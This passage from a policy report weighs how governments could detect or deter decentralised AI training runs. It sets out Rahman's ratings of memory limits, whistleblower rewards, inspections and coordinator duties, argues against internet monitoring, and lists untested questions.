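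Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that AI compute is ordinary distributed computing, so governments cannot govern it as a separate category. This is a strong objection to monitoring home GPUs, because the same card can train models, run games and edit video. The objection is weaker against rules for data centres. A hall full of H100s is easy to tell from a gaming PC, and the United States has restricted exports of such chips for years without controlling computing in general.

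*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study from MIRI, most directly tests whether developers could evade the rules. It finds that a determined developer could, at extra cost, spread training above existing thresholds over unregistered hardware. This finding rests on a computer model rather than an actual training run. Rahman fitted its main formulas to experiments with at most 16 copies of an AI model training at once, then applied them to up to 250 times as many. He also modelled mainly data-centre chips and assumed a well-funded developer with enough good training data. The study therefore suggests that small clusters of professional hardware could be used to evade the rules, but it does not show that home GPUs would suffice.

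Much of this disagreement stems from the difference between relative and absolute capability. Heim and Pilz are probably right that governments can identify whoever trains the most capable models, but that does not help a government that wants to prevent private actors from obtaining a fixed level of capability.

### Measures between the two main options

Governments could take narrower measures than monitoring every graphics card or banning research. Rahman rates several by how well they would work and how much they would burden uninvolved people. His ratings are judgements rather than test results, and concern a developer using mainly data-centre chips. The last column of the table covers what each measure would do about home GPUs.

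| Measure | Effect on private groups (Rahman) | Burden on others (Rahman) | Likely effect on a network of home GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory limit beside the cluster threshold | Medium | Low | Very little |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Very low | Useful against a secret network |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Low | Weak until somebody supplies an address |
| Purchase and financial records | Not rated | Not rated | Weak for cards people already own, better for payments to contributors |
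| Duties on coordinators | Not rated | Not rated | Strong while there is a coordinator |
| Monitoring household internet traffic | Very low | Medium | Very weak |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Extreme | Slower training, and slower internet for everyone |

Rahman rates no measure above medium against a government running its own secret programme. He also recommends a chip registry with location checks, which would face the difficulties described earlier if applied to home GPUs.

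The version of MIRI's agreement that Rahman examined had no **memory limit**, and he recommended adding the limit of 1,280 gigabytes described earlier. He would count only the high-bandwidth memory in specialised AI chips, which would exempt animation studios that use ordinary graphics cards. Gaming cards use a cheaper kind of memory, so the 41 RTX 5090s that would exceed a limit on all memory would not count towards Rahman's.

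**Whistleblower rewards** work better as a project grows. If each participant has a probability *p* of reporting the project in a year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of *n* participants does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each participant independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing a training run in a year, a group of 20 has an 18 percent chance of exposure and a group of 600 has more than a 99 percent chance. But real participants influence one another, and people who believe in a project may never report it. Contributors must also know that the run is illegal to report it as such.

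Rahman suggests rewarding people who report unauthorised training runs. The US Senate had already passed a similar measure when Rahman wrote, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report violations of chip export controls. Rewards need no new hardware and do not require anyone to monitor innocent people, though false reports could cause innocent people to be investigated.

**Short-notice inspections** have a precedent in the New START nuclear arms treaty, which allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each a year at the other's nuclear sites. Rahman expects that inspecting even one site in a network could provide evidence about the rest. He advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time, since a training run can survive the loss of a few machines. Inspectors could not choose homes at random, because they would need legal grounds to enter and would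 almost always find nothing.

**Purchase and financial records** can expose an organisation that buys a large amount of AI hardware without a clear reason. Rahman compares this to how banks and police look for people who split deposits to avoid reporting rules. Networks of home GPUs would be harder to find, because most owners would have bought their cards for games. But a project that paid thousands of contributors, unlike one run by volunteers, would leave a trail of payments, and investigators already know how to follow many cryptocurrency transactions.

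**Duties on coordinators** would fit how people organise decentralised training today. A law could require the organiser of any run above a certain size to register it, estimate its total compute, keep records of the contributors and retain a way to halt it. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have covered Covenant-72B but not INTELLECT-1 or Pluralis-8B. The direct burden would fall on a few companies and research groups, although contributors would lose some anonymity.

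Such a law could also drive organisers away from designs they can control. If having an off-switch made a company liable for a run, it might publish software that needed no coordinator and then withdraw. Legislators could reduce this incentive by keeping duties light for organisers who cooperate and reserving serious penalties for those who deliberately remove every means of stopping a run. A ban on publishing the software would face the free-speech objections described earlier.

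### Why not watch the internet?

Rahman rejects monitoring household internet traffic, even though the participants in a training run must communicate. Almost all traffic is encrypted, so an internet provider could see only how much data a customer sends and where it goes, and low-communication training can keep that amount within what ordinary households use. Monitoring would therefore collect records about everyone and still miss most training. In the EU, it would also conflict with court rulings against general retention of traffic data.

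A cap on internet speed would make decentralised training slower and more expensive. But there are too many broadband customers to check, and a cap low enough to matter would disrupt video calls, remote work and entertainment for millions of people. Developers could respond by exchanging updates even less often. Rahman calls the burden extreme and does not recommend caps.

### Preparing for wider access

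Even if a government cannot make enforcement reliable, it can still reduce the harm that a widely available model could do. Like other researchers, Kryś and colleagues call for more work on societal resilience. They add that government intervention may be unnecessary if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and defences improve in time. Hyperdimensional goes further, arguing that policymakers should assume they do not control AI, then build the institutions and laws needed to keep order.

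Preparation means making particular attacks harder, whoever trained the model used in them. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Software firms can use the strongest models to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker ones. Hospitals and public health agencies can get better at detecting outbreaks and treating patients. These measures would also help against natural diseases and ordinary criminals, and none of them requires monitoring home computers.

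For now, the deadline for most preparations depends on open releases rather than decentralised training. Downloadable models trail frontier models by months, whereas Covenant-72B came more than two and a half years after the Meta model it roughly matched.

MIRI rejects preparation as a substitute for controls, for the reasons given earlier. But preparation is useful even if controls succeed, and it is the only measure discussed here that still works after an undetected training run has finished.

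### What nobody has tested

No regulator has publicly tried to find or stop a decentralised run that its organisers wanted to hide. The available experience comes from open projects, which published their methods and had no reason to resist. The EU has not published a decision on who counts as the provider when many independent contributors train a model. No government has offered a reward for reporting an unauthorised training run, so the 1 percent in the calculation above is only an illustration.

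The technical evidence has similar gaps, such as the missing tests of workload classifiers and power monitoring described earlier. Nobody has shown that several hundred ordinary home computers can train a competitive model without a company's machines holding part of the model. Since no large peer-to-peer run exists, nobody knows whether prosecuting a few contributors would make the others leave.

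A government could investigate some of this cheaply and safely. It could pay a research group to train a small, harmless model on a few hundred volunteers' graphics cards. Investigators would then try to find the participants and stop the run, using only the powers that a proposed law would allow. The exercise would measure how many participants they found, how many innocent people they suspected and how long they took to stop the run.
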